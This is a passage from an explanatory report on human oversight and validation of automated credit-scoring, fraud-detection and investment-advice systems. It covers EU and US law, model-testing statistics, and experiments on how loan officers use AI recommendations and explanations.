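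Protection against that kind of discrimination is now in dispute. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announces an October lawsuit by two organisations against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that writes Regulation B. The organisations, represented by Rouzer's employer, the National Consumer Law Center, say the Bureau has eliminated or narrowed three longstanding protections. The changes the Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination and did not affect the duty to give reasons.

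### When a credit score counts as the decision

European law comes closer to requiring a human reviewer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A lender might think it can comply by having an employee read the score and click "decline".

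In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies that sell credit scores to leave responsibility for a decision with the lender. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without an explanation from either company, since SCHUFA would say that it decides nothing and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

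So whether a score legally counts as advice or a decision can depend on how the lender's staff use it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The ruling sets no threshold for how often staff must follow a score before it counts as a decision. The rate of agreement would be a poor test, since loan officers may have reached the same answer on their own. To show that they had, a bank would need to record their judgments before they saw the score.

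Article 22 still allows a fully automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, if another law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to reword the article so that a firm could use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. Kupfer and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that passive approval of the machine's output doesn't count as human oversight, and that a reviewer has to assess the case actively.

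### The AI Act's human overseers

The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The developer must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act also names automation bias as something overseers should be able to stay aware of. The lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027.

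The Act requires effective oversight, but a person doesn't have to approve every loan. Checking a sample or reviewing only unusual cases could be enough. Systems that detect financial fraud, such as a card company's filter, are exempt from these duties. Article 22 may still apply if an automated fraud finding affects someone seriously enough. Closing a person's only bank account would be a stronger case than declining one restaurant bill. The credit category also excludes scores for companies, because it covers only natural persons.

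It is sensible to require that overseers know about automation bias and can override the system, but the experiments give little reason to think this is enough. In *Check the box!*, warning people about errors made them check more but didn't improve their choices. In the Commission's oversight experiment, professionals who could overrule a biased AI still picked up some of its bias. A regulator who inspects only the training materials and the override button won't learn whether the overseer catches mistakes.

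### Advisers who can't blame the software

Investment law mostly makes firms responsible for their advice, regardless of how they produce it. In the United States, an investment adviser owes clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The adviser must have a reasonable basis for believing the advice is in the client's best interest, and must disclose conflicts of interest fully and fairly. Automated advisers registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, owe the same duties. Under EU rules, using an automated system does not reduce a firm's responsibility to assess whether an investment suits the client.

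This approach works well for mistakes that clients can't see. A saver may like a chatbot that has misunderstood her tolerance for risk, as the participants in Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment seemed to. The firm can compare thousands of interviews with what clients later say they wanted, so it makes sense to place the duty on the firm. A general-purpose chatbot that discusses shares may not count as an adviser, so its users may lack this protection.

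### Does the reviewer just take the blame?

The most serious objection to human review is that it may protect the firm more than the customer. An employee signs off on decisions she has no time to examine, and when one goes wrong, the firm points to her signature. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

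The workload supports the objection, since an officer who has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* argues that productivity targets and lack of time lead reviewers to accept AI output routinely instead of scrutinizing it, and that this is a rational response to the job as well as a cognitive bias. Making such an officer more accountable would make her worry more but give her no more time to check each file.

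There is little evidence on who gets the blame. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), an AI corrected a human adviser during a simulated advice session. Participants' trust ratings suggested that they held the adviser responsible, but the study didn't measure responsibility directly, and the AI was always right when it stepped in. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when someone followed advice to behave generously, observers assigned more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI one (37.5 against 35.0). The difference is small and concerns credit for a good deed, so it is weak evidence about blame for a bad loan.

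However, Almog cites a 2024 study by Albright suggesting that algorithmic recommendations shield judges from blame when they make visible mistakes. A judge can say that she followed the recommendation, and so can a loan officer. Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that people would avoid blame this way, which leaves the customer with a decision that nobody takes responsibility for.

I think these are good arguments against nominal review, but not against having a reviewer. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that no algorithm can account for every condition, so some suggestions will be wrong or misleading. When that happens, the customer needs to reach someone who can consider new facts and change the outcome. Even a hurried employee would probably have stopped some of the false fraud accusations that software generated in Michigan.

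Real control requires time, access to the underlying facts, and permission to disagree without being punished. A lender can provide the time without hiring anyone by letting the software decide the clear cases. An officer who sees only the 20 applications closest to the cut-off has 24 minutes for each. Somebody would still have to check a random sample of the other 180, because the software can be wrong about cases it classifies as clear.

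A lender can also measure whether its reviewer has any control by planting 20 recommendations that a document in the file plainly contradicts, and correcting them before they reach a customer. Catching 17 would suggest that her approval is a useful check, but if she catches only two, the lender shouldn't present it to a court or a customer as human oversight, and should look at her workload before blaming her.

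People should also be held responsible for what they control. An officer can fairly be blamed for ignoring a payslip she had in front of her. The manager who set her quota should answer for the 2.4 minutes, and the firm should answer for the quality of the score, which regulators' rules on testing models already partly cover. Naming a reviewer is therefore compatible with also holding the firm liable, which the EU's rules on automated investment advice do.

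## What would show that such a system deserves trust?

A firm can answer for the quality of its score only if somebody has tested it. The basic test compares the system's output with what happened afterwards. With loans, card fraud and stocks, that comparison can easily make a poor system look good.

### From a stated purpose to live use

A lender considering replacing its credit score should first write down what the new score is for, such as two-year loans to individuals, and what counts as a default, such as being 90 days late within the first year. Otherwise someone can pick the definition that gives the best result. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other federal bank regulators in April 2026, also recommends starting with a clear statement of purpose.

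The lender then tests the score on loans that the developers didn't use to build it. A flexible model can fit accidents in the data used to build it, such as a street where three borrowers happened to default. This problem, called overfitting, shows up only on new cases. The test loans should also be more recent than the loans used to build the score, because the lender will use it on future applicants.

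Testing a model on held-back data can still miss a problem. If the original data don't represent the people the lender will serve, the part held back for testing won't either. This point comes from *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

A new score doesn't have to be perfect, but it should beat the present method. Say the lender has 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted, and each method would have refused 1,000 of them:

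| Borrowers | Good ones refused, present method | Good ones refused, new score | Defaulters refused, present method | Defaulters refused, new score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 salaried | 560 | 350 | 90 | 150 |
| 2,000 self-employed | 290 | 450 | 60 | 50 |
| All 10,000 | 850 | 800 | 150 | 200 |

The new score is better overall but worse for self-employed borrowers, because it approves more who default and rejects more who would repay. If a repaid loan earns $12,000 and a default loses $48,000, the new score gains the lender $5.4 million on salaried borrowers and loses it $2.4 million on the self-employed. The lender would do best to use it only for salaried applicants for now. It should check that the difference holds on fresh loans, because anyone who compares enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. If the groups were men and women, using a different score for each could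 be illegal, and the lender would have to fix the score instead.

Developers often look for such faults with software that ranks the facts behind a model's output. The PRA warns that the popular ranking methods assume the facts are unrelated, which is rarely true. Income and rent tend to rise together, for example, so the software may put them in the wrong order. An American lender that relied on such a ranking could give a refused applicant the wrong reason.

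Before the score affects anyone, the lender can run it on live applications while staff decide without seeing it. This can expose faults that don't show up in past data. For example, the old records might include the number of phone calls to each borrower, which predicts default very well because the lender mostly phones people who have missed a payment. For a new applicant this number is always zero, so the score loses its best predictor as soon as the trial starts.

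Once the score is in use, the lender has to keep comparing the score's predictions with outcomes. The PRA thinks a check every six months may be too infrequent for models that update themselves. It suggests having an approved fallback ready in case such a model deteriorates suddenly.

The American regulators also want models validated by experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get a model changed. They generally want this done before a model is first used, but they allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, if the bank takes precautions like limiting the model's use.

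### What supervisors changed in 2025 and 2026

The April guidance replaced American guidance from 2011. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank just for not following it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

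The guidance doesn't cover the oldest kind of system, software that applies fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Authorizer's Assistant at American Express. It also excludes the newest kinds, agents and generative AI (AI that produces text or other content).

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework mainly for generative AI and agents, including their use in credit decisions and fraud detection. Following a presidential order, it calls AI "Super Intelligence". Examiners can judge a system by the harm it could do and the authority it has, not by how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more scrutiny than a sophisticated one that only drafts documents. The framework creates no new obligations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues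 Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have had their own questions and risk tiers since September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

In Britain the main document is the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. It applies to banks permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and it covers models they buy as well as those they build. Independent validation is one of its five principles. The PRA has expected these banks since April to assess how they manage their stress-testing models against *SS1/23*, according to its *LIAF01/26* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists no new AI-specific rules from the PRA or the FCA. The FCA was due to publish examples of good and poor practice late in 2026, according to A&O Shearman's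 *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

The EU's AI Act will require developers of credit-scoring systems to test them against measures and thresholds they set in advance, though this duty has been postponed. Regulation Tomorrow, a legal news site, reports that the European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking law in November 2025 and found no significant contradictions and no immediate need for new guidelines.

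There is still no settled way to validate generative AI. At roundtables in late 2025, several firms told the Bank of England (2026) that their traditional approach, which emphasises understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, wouldn't remain workable. Several suggested testing and monitoring outcomes more. A lender could test a language model that summarises loan files by giving it the same file many times, changing details that shouldn't matter, and checking every figure in the summary.

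Rare mistakes take many tests to find. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 perfect summaries, the error rate could still be 1%, or 500 faulty summaries in 50,000. The lender would also have to repeat the tests whenever the vendor changed the model.

### Loans that have not gone bad yet

New loans look safe because the borrowers have had little time to default. A lender might have 10,000 older loans, 5% of which have defaulted. If it introduces a new score and makes another 10,000 loans, of which 1% have defaulted so far, its overall default rate drops to 3%, even though the new loans may eventually default as often as the old ones.

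The lender should compare loans at the same age, such as twelve months after it made them, which means waiting a year after the last loan in the test. If the economy was strong that year, the result won't show how the score performs in a recession.

The lender also needs a large number of loans. To tell a default rate of *p*₁ from one of *p*₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

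The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the rates are the same (5% significance). The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference when it is real (80% power). Telling a 4% rate from a 5% rate takes about 6,700 loans in each group, and telling 4.5% from 5% takes about 28,000.

Checking a subgroup takes even more loans. If one borrower in ten is self-employed, the lender needs about 67,000 loans in each group to tell 4% from 5% among the self-employed. Many small lenders will never make that many, so they can detect only large differences unless they pool data with other lenders.

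### The applicants nobody lent to

A lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can check whether it would have refused past defaulters if it had used a new score, but not whether the applicants it refused and would have approved with that score were good risks.

The missing outcomes can also bias a model's predictions. Suppose 1,000 people on low incomes apply, and officers approve only the 300 whose families will support them, a fact that isn't in the data. Of those 300, 4% default, while 15% of the other 700 would have defaulted. A model trained on the approved loans would therefore predict a 4% default rate for people on low incomes. If the lender relies on that prediction and approves all 1,000, 11.7% will default. Testing the model on held-back loans won't reveal the problem, because those borrowers had family support too.

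Some lenders fill in the missing repayment data by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like similar approved ones, which is one form of reject inference. In this example, that assumption would repeat the mistake. Other lenders check whether the people they refused repaid another lender, but this works only for those who got a loan elsewhere, and the terms may have been different.

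A more reliable method is to approve a few of the refused applicants at random. With the profits and losses used earlier, the lender breaks even when 20% of borrowers default. Each year 10,000 applicants fall just short of its cut-off, and it thinks 25% of them would default. It approves 400 of these at random. Each loan has an expected result of

0.75 × $12,000 − 0.25 × $48,000 = −$3,000

so the lender expects the experiment to cost $1.2 million.

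If 100 of the 400 borrowers default, the true rate is probably between 21% and 29%, and the lender was right to refuse such people. If only 60 default, the rate is probably below 19%. The best estimate would be 15%, and at that rate each loan earns $3,000 on average. The lender would have been giving up about $30 million a year by refusing all 10,000, and the experiment would have made a profit.

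The choice has to be random, because officers who picked the 400 themselves would look for family support and recreate the original problem. It also makes sense to stay close to the cut-off, because a loan to someone with a 50% chance of default loses $18,000 on average, six times as much as a loan near the cut-off, and may leave the borrower with a debt he can't pay. But this means the lender learns little about applicants far below the cut-off.

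### Wrong labels and thieves who adapt

Card companies find out sooner than lenders whether a prediction was right, but some of their records are wrong because some cardholders overlook fraud on their statements and others dispute purchases they made themselves. Suppose a million payments include 1,000 frauds, of which 100 go unreported, and cardholders wrongly dispute 200 honest payments. The company would record 1,100 frauds, of which only 900 are real. Measured against those records, a perfect filter, which flags all 1,000 real frauds and nothing else, would appear to catch 82% of frauds and raise 100 false alarms.

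The company also doesn't know how many of the payments it blocked were legitimate. To find out, it can let through a small random sample of the payments it would otherwise block, preferably low-value ones, just as a lender approves a few applicants it would otherwise refuse. The random checks by analysts that Deng proposed lose less money to thieves, but an analyst may be wrong.

Thieves also adapt to the system faster than borrowers do. A test on last year's payments shows how well a filter would have caught last year's thieves, who weren't trying to get past it. If the filter blocks purchases of expensive electronics, thieves may switch to gift cards. The PRA warns that developers often test models on clean data and then use them against adversaries, so the test results overstate how well the models will work.

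Splitting the data at random also makes a fraud filter's test results look better than they should. A gang might use a batch of stolen cards at the same few shops for a week. A random split puts some of those payments in the data used to build the filter and the rest in the test, so the filter can catch the rest by matching them to payments it was built on. A company will get a more realistic result if it builds the filter on payments up to June and tests it on payments from July onwards.

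It can also measure how quickly the filter goes out of date. If a filter catches 90% of frauds in its first month and 70% in its fourth, a six-monthly review is too slow. Paying testers to try to get fake purchases past the filter would show some of its weaknesses before thieves find them.

### The best of a hundred worthless strategies

Stock prices are public, so a developer can test a trading strategy on years of past data in minutes. Developers may therefore test hundreds of strategies and show investors only the best one. Even if none of them has any merit, the best one will probably look good.

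Investors often compare strategies by their Sharpe ratios, or reward per unit of risk. A worthless strategy has a true ratio of 0. Measured over *T* years, though, its annual ratio varies by luck, with a standard deviation of about 1 ÷ √*T*. In *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, Bailey and López de Prado (2014) give a formula for the best result to expect from *N* independent, worthless strategies:

expected best ≈ σ × [(1 − γ) × Z(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Z(1 − 1/(*N*e))]

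Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured ratios, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Z(*x*) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it. For 100 strategies, the two Z values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket comes to 2.53. With five years of data, σ is about 0.45, so the best strategy's expected annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.1 by luck alone. That is more than twice the US stock market's long-run ratio of about 0.4.

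| Worthless strategies tested | Expected best ratio, 5 years of data | Expected best ratio, 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

Many strategies are variations on each other, so 100 strategies may amount to far fewer independent attempts. An investor can't correct for luck unless the developer discloses how many strategies it tried.

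*All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where people wrote and tested trading programs. A strategy's Sharpe ratio on past data explained less than 2.5% of the variation in how strategies performed afterwards. The more tests a user had run on a strategy, the further its later performance fell short of the tests.

Holding back recent prices for a final test works only if the developer uses them once. Someone who tries 100 strategies on the held-back prices and keeps the winner has used those prices to choose a strategy, and needs different ones to test it. A language model's training data may also describe the price changes the model is supposed to predict, so it needs a test on prices from after that data ends.

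A record of live recommendations avoids most of these problems, provided the developer doesn't run many systems and publicise only the winners. But with average luck, even a good strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 needs a record of about 15 years before its results differ from zero at the 5% significance level.

### What a vendor's accuracy figure leaves out

A bank choosing a fraud filter needs to know what share of frauds it catches, and how many false alarms it raises, at the threshold the bank will use. With those figures, the bank can work out what the mistakes would cost. An advertised accuracy of 99% doesn't provide either figure. The filter in the earlier fraud example, which caught 90% of frauds and flagged 1% of honest payments, was 99% accurate, but a filter that flagged nothing would have been 99.9% accurate, because only one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent.

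The figure also depends on which cases the vendor used. A vendor may have tested a loan score only on approved borrowers, in good years, or at a lender with very different customers. It may have dropped files with missing information, which are often the hardest to judge. The answers counted as correct may be the opinions of experts like those who supplied the system's rules, which may be a weakness of the 96.5% test result at American Express. A vendor that tried 50 versions and reported the best one has also benefited from luck, like the developer of trading strategies.

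A bank can test a product without seeing its code. It can send the vendor 10,000 past applications without saying which borrowers defaulted, then compare the vendor's scores with what happened. The applications should be more recent than the vendor's own data. The April guidance recommends validating bought models even if the vendor keeps its methods secret. US regulators proposed new guidance on suppliers in September (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026) and extended the public comment period in November.

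### A good score doesn't guarantee good decisions

These tests measure the system alone. If the system advises loan officers, the lender also needs to know how well they decide after seeing its advice. Even the car lender's randomised trial didn't measure this, because it compared software working alone with people working alone.

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *u* the share of right recommendations that the officer rejects, and *w* the share of wrong ones that she rejects. In a yes-or-no decision, she improves on the system only if

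*w* ÷ *u* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*)

To improve on a system that is right 80% of the time, a person reviewing its recommendations must be more than 4 times as likely to reject a wrong one as a right one. If the system is right 95% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely.

The officer who made 81 right decisions out of 100 rejected 25% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. That ratio of 5 was just enough to improve on a system that was right 80% of the time. If the lender bought a system that was right 90% of the time and she behaved the same way, 88% of her decisions would be right. That is better than before, but if all mistakes cost the same, the lender would do better still by letting the new system decide alone. She might also put in less effort with the more accurate system, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did.

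A lender can test whether a credit-scoring system deserves trust by randomly assigning applications to officers without the score, the score alone, or officers with the score. Telling a 4% default rate from a 5% one would take about 6,700 loans in each group, or roughly 20,000 in total. The lender should also compare profit per application, because default rates alone would make whichever group refused the most people look best. It should repeat the test later, because officers who check carefully in the first month may have stopped by the third year.

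Once loan officers use the score, its record also reflects their judgment. If they refuse the riskiest applicants it recommends, fewer of its recommendations end in default, and the score looks more accurate than it is. If the lender then relies on the score alone because of that record, defaults will rise.

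## How much weight should a decision-maker give a system that has not been validated?

A proper test of a credit score can take a year or more, and loan officers may see its recommendations in the meantime. Ignoring them would waste useful advice if the score is good, but the seller's accuracy figures are unverified. The right weight depends on how close the decision was without the advice, how informative the system would be if it worked, and how likely it is to work.

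### One rejection, step by step

Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 10 and a default loses it 60. By the same break-even formula as for overrides, approving a loan makes money on average when the chance of default is below 10 ÷ (10 + 60), or about 14.3%. An officer reads an application and puts the chance of default at 10%, so she would approve it. The system then recommends rejection.

The seller says the system rejects 70% of people who would default and 10% of those who would repay. The officer expects that, out of 1,000 applicants like this one, 100 would default and 900 would repay. If the seller is right, the system rejects 70 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. Of those 160 people, 70 (about 44%) would default, so she should refuse the loan.

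But the system may be uninformative. Suppose it rejects 16% of applicants whether or not they would repay. It still rejects 160 of the 1,000, and only 16 of those 160 would default. A rejected applicant's chance of default stays at 10%, so she should approve the loan.

Let *w* be the probability, in the officer's view, that the system works as claimed. After a rejection, the chance of default is

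0.4375*w* + 0.10(1 − *w*)

which is above 1 in 7 when *w* is above about 13%. She should therefore refuse the loan if she gives the system at least about a 13% chance of working.

That is a low bar, because approving someone the system rejects loses 20.6 on average if the system works, while refusing them gives up an average profit of only 3 if it is uninformative.

The bar rises quickly for safer applicants:

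| Officer's own estimate of default | Estimate after a rejection, if the system works | Chance of working needed to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.5% | Approve even if certain it works |
| 5% | 27% | 47% |
| 10% | 44% | 13% |
| 12% | 49% | 6% |

The officer also needs to be more confident that the system works when it recommends approval. If she puts an applicant's risk of default at 20% and the system says approve, she needs about a 48% chance that it works before she should lend. This system's approvals are weaker evidence than its rejections. If it works, a rejection multiplies the odds of default by seven, while an approval only divides them by three.

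The 13% threshold depends on the seller's figures. If a working system rejected only 40% of defaulters and 13% of good borrowers, she would need to give it about a 29% chance of working before refusing the loan. The system could also be worse than uninformative. Suppose she gives it a 15% chance of working and a 30% chance of being backwards, rejecting 10% of defaulters and 17% of good borrowers. She should then approve the loan. If the system were merely uninformative whenever it didn't work, a 15% chance of working would be enough to refuse the loan.

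She can base her starting estimate of *w* on the lender's experience with similar products. If three of the last ten scores the lender bought did roughly what their sellers claimed, 30% is a reasonable estimate. She can't learn *w* from the rejection itself, because in this example the system rejects 16% of such applicants whether it works or not.

When the decision is close, the decision-maker may do best to find out more first. At the break-even point, a check that revealed for certain whether the applicant would repay would be worth about 8.6, nearly the whole profit on a good loan. No real check is that reliable, but an imperfect one, such as a phone call to the applicant's employer, can still be worth making.

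### When the officer and the system read the same file

The calculation assumes that the system's errors are independent of the officer's estimate. Among people who would default, the system is equally likely to catch those who worry her and those who don't, and among people who would repay, it is equally likely to wrongly flag either group. This is rarely true, because the officer and the system usually rely on much of the same information.

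Suppose the applicant has made three late payments, and the officer already took them into account when she put his chance of default at 10%. If the system rejects him because of those same payments, the rejection gives her no new information. The chance of default stays at 10%, even if the system is as accurate overall as the seller says.

Partial overlap is more likely. Among applicants she gives a 10% chance of default, the system might reject 30% of those who would default and 14.4% of those who would repay. A rejection would then raise the chance of default to about 19%, and she would need to think there was about a 49% chance that the system works, instead of 13%.

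Overlap between a decision-maker's information and the system's can also be a reason to give the system more weight. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) describes a decision-maker who treats her own judgement and an AI's score as independent when they are highly correlated. The AI already has all her information, so she counts that information twice and gives her own opinion too much weight. In this example, she should follow the AI.

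As with overrides, the weight should depend on whether the system or the loan officer has information the other lacks. If the system has data on the applicant's debts at other banks and the officer doesn't, she should give its rejection more weight. She can't judge this unless the lender tells her what data the system uses.

### Telling people how accurate the system is

People who know nothing about a system's accuracy still have to assume some level of accuracy. In the 1950s television show *To Tell the Truth*, three contestants claimed to be the same person and only one was honest. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, gave 545 people transcripts of five episodes each and offered a bonus for identifying the honest contestant. Random guesses would be right a third of the time.

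After answering, participants saw the choice that GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, had made for each transcript, and they could switch to it. The researchers had picked sets of transcripts on which GPT-4 was right once, twice or three times out of five. They told about half the participants how accurate GPT-4 was.

| AI's accuracy | Did people know it? | Own accuracy | Switched to the AI | Final accuracy |
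|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% |

People who used the worst AI without knowing its accuracy did worse than they had alone. Those who knew its accuracy switched less often, and their results hardly changed. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure prevented the harm. However, both groups finished at about 25%, and the informed group had started lower, apparently by chance, so its results had less room to fall. The results for the AI that was 40% accurate are better evidence for disclosure, because the informed group finished significantly higher than the uninformed group.

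Participants who weren't told the AI's accuracy expected it to be right on about three transcripts out of five, regardless of how good it really was. Bank officers who are given an untested score without comment may make a similarly generous assumption about its accuracy.

Bhattacharya and colleagues could disclose an accuracy figure because they knew the right answers. A lender using an unvalidated system can truthfully say only that nobody has tested it on applicants like these. The experiment didn't test whether such a warning would make people cautious enough.

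On the transcripts where GPT-4 did worst, people's own answers were also right only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so much of what misled GPT-4 probably misled them too.

Telling people the AI's accuracy didn't make them rely enough on good advice, either. Those who knew that the AI was right 60% of the time changed their answers on only 23% of transcripts. They would have done much better by always adopting its answer, but they were about 60% confident in their own answers, which were right only 36% of the time.

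### Do explanations help people spot bad advice?

A seller that can't prove its system works may offer explanations instead. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested explanations with 306 people who judged ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right on seven of the ten, after which they could change their answer.

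One group saw only the recommendation. A second could use a dashboard to explore explanations, including which facts had mattered most and what would have changed the outcome. Two more groups got the explanations from a scripted chatbot. For one of these groups, the chatbot also compared the AI's reasoning with the reasons the participant had given. The last group could question a chatbot based on GPT-4.

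| What came with the recommendation | Switched to the AI after disagreeing | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 57% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 58% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot that used the person's reasons | 57% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 57% | 11% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to switch, but none significantly improved accuracy. People with the GPT-4 chatbot spent 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 for those with no explanation, and they almost never kept a right answer when the AI was wrong. He and colleagues added the chatbot group after planning the main experiment, and each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so the 11% is a rough figure, though the general pattern is clearer.

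Someone who always followed the AI would have been right on 70% of applications, more than any group achieved, so relying on it more did little harm in this experiment. With a worse AI, the same explanations could have done much more harm, because people became more willing to follow the AI's advice without getting better at spotting its mistakes.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 lay people to judge 12 loans with AI advice that was right on eight. As an explanation, some participants also saw how much money the AI expected them to make or lose with each choice. This group followed 70.9% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 62.0% among people who had no explanation and 62.5% among people who saw which facts had influenced the advice.

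This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Accuracy was also about the same in all three groups, because people who saw the predicted amounts followed more of the right recommendations as well. Most of the extra reliance was on recommendations to refuse loans that the AI predicted would lose money.

An AI advisor's forecast that a loan will lose $2,000 comes from the same model as its recommendation to reject the loan. If nobody has tested the model, the forecast is no better supported than the recommendation, even though the dollar figure looks like a fact about the loan.

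The type of explanation seems to matter. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reports an experiment with 288 people in which listing the facts behind a loan decision didn't improve accuracy. Showing similar applications on which the AI would have decided differently did improve it, although participants found these examples harder to understand. Perhaps people notice a mistake more easily when they see that a small change in income would turn a refusal into an approval.

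*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) provides the best evidence that explanations can help, because it reports a field experiment at a microloan company. Evaluators who had a lot of information about applicants but no explanations did no better than the algorithm alone. Explanations without the extra information didn't help either. When evaluators had both, fewer loans defaulted than when the algorithm decided alone.

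A lender can reduce defaults just by refusing more people, but Lu and Zhang also report more accurate predictions and smaller gender gaps. They found that the combination made evaluators rethink cases and connect newly supplied facts with others they had overlooked, which sometimes exposed the algorithm's mistakes.

In He and colleagues' experiment, participants had only the 11 facts that the AI had already used. An explanation could show them how the AI had weighed those facts, but they had little to check it against. An evaluator who knows that a missed payment followed a hospital stay can recognise when the algorithm has misinterpreted it. Such knowledge may also be why evaluators with explanations chose better cases to dispute in the disagreement experiment that Lu described to ASU News. A lender with an untested system should therefore give its officers more facts about the applicant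 along with the explanation.

Loan officers may not look at an AI's explanations even when they are available. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), people acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. They avoided the explanations less when these appeared purely financial. In a second experiment, people undervalued explanations even when they would have made their decisions more accurate.

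### A yes or no instead of a score

Some lenders show officers a probability, and others show only whether an applicant passed. Dreyfuss and Hoong compared the two with 149 American loan specialists, who averaged 12 years' experience. Each specialist made 50 decisions about real past applications, ten with each of five displays, and earned 10 cents for each right answer.

| What specialists saw | Right decisions |
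|---|---|
| The application only | 68% |
| The application and the AI's probability of repayment | 70% |
| The application and whether that probability was above 30% | 69% |
| The application and whether it was above 50% | 74% |
| The application and whether it was above 70% | 67% |

Specialists did better with the simple signal at 50% than with the full score, although the signal contained less information. They also decided about three seconds faster.

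When people give an AI's score too little weight, showing them a less precise score can improve their decisions. Suppose a loan specialist leans towards refusing an applicant. A score of 60 should persuade her to approve, because the AI has already taken into account everything she can see, but she doesn't find it convincing, though she would approve at 95. If the screen shows only "above 50", she can't tell a 60 from a 95. She knows that scores above 50 are fairly high on average, so she approves in both cases.

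The line should be where the best decision changes. For the specialists, that was a 50% chance of repayment, because a wrong approval and a wrong refusal cost them the same amount. A line at 30% would group applicants who should get a loan with some who shouldn't, and a line at 70% would group applicants who should be refused with some who shouldn't. With the profits and losses in this section's example, the line should be at 86%. More than half the specialists preferred the simple signal or no AI at all to the full score, but many would have set the line above 50%, which suggests that users shouldn't choose it by instinct.

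This method is therefore better suited to a system that has already passed its tests. On its own, the AI in the experiment would have been right on 82% of applications, and the researchers told specialists how it performed. With an untested system, an applicant scored at 50% might actually have a 30% chance of repaying, and nobody would know what score should be enough for approval. A simple "yes" would also not show that the applicant had barely passed.

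The specialists also had no information that the AI lacked. Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory suggests that the same line is often close to the best even when people do have such information, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Confidence, second opinions and a first answer

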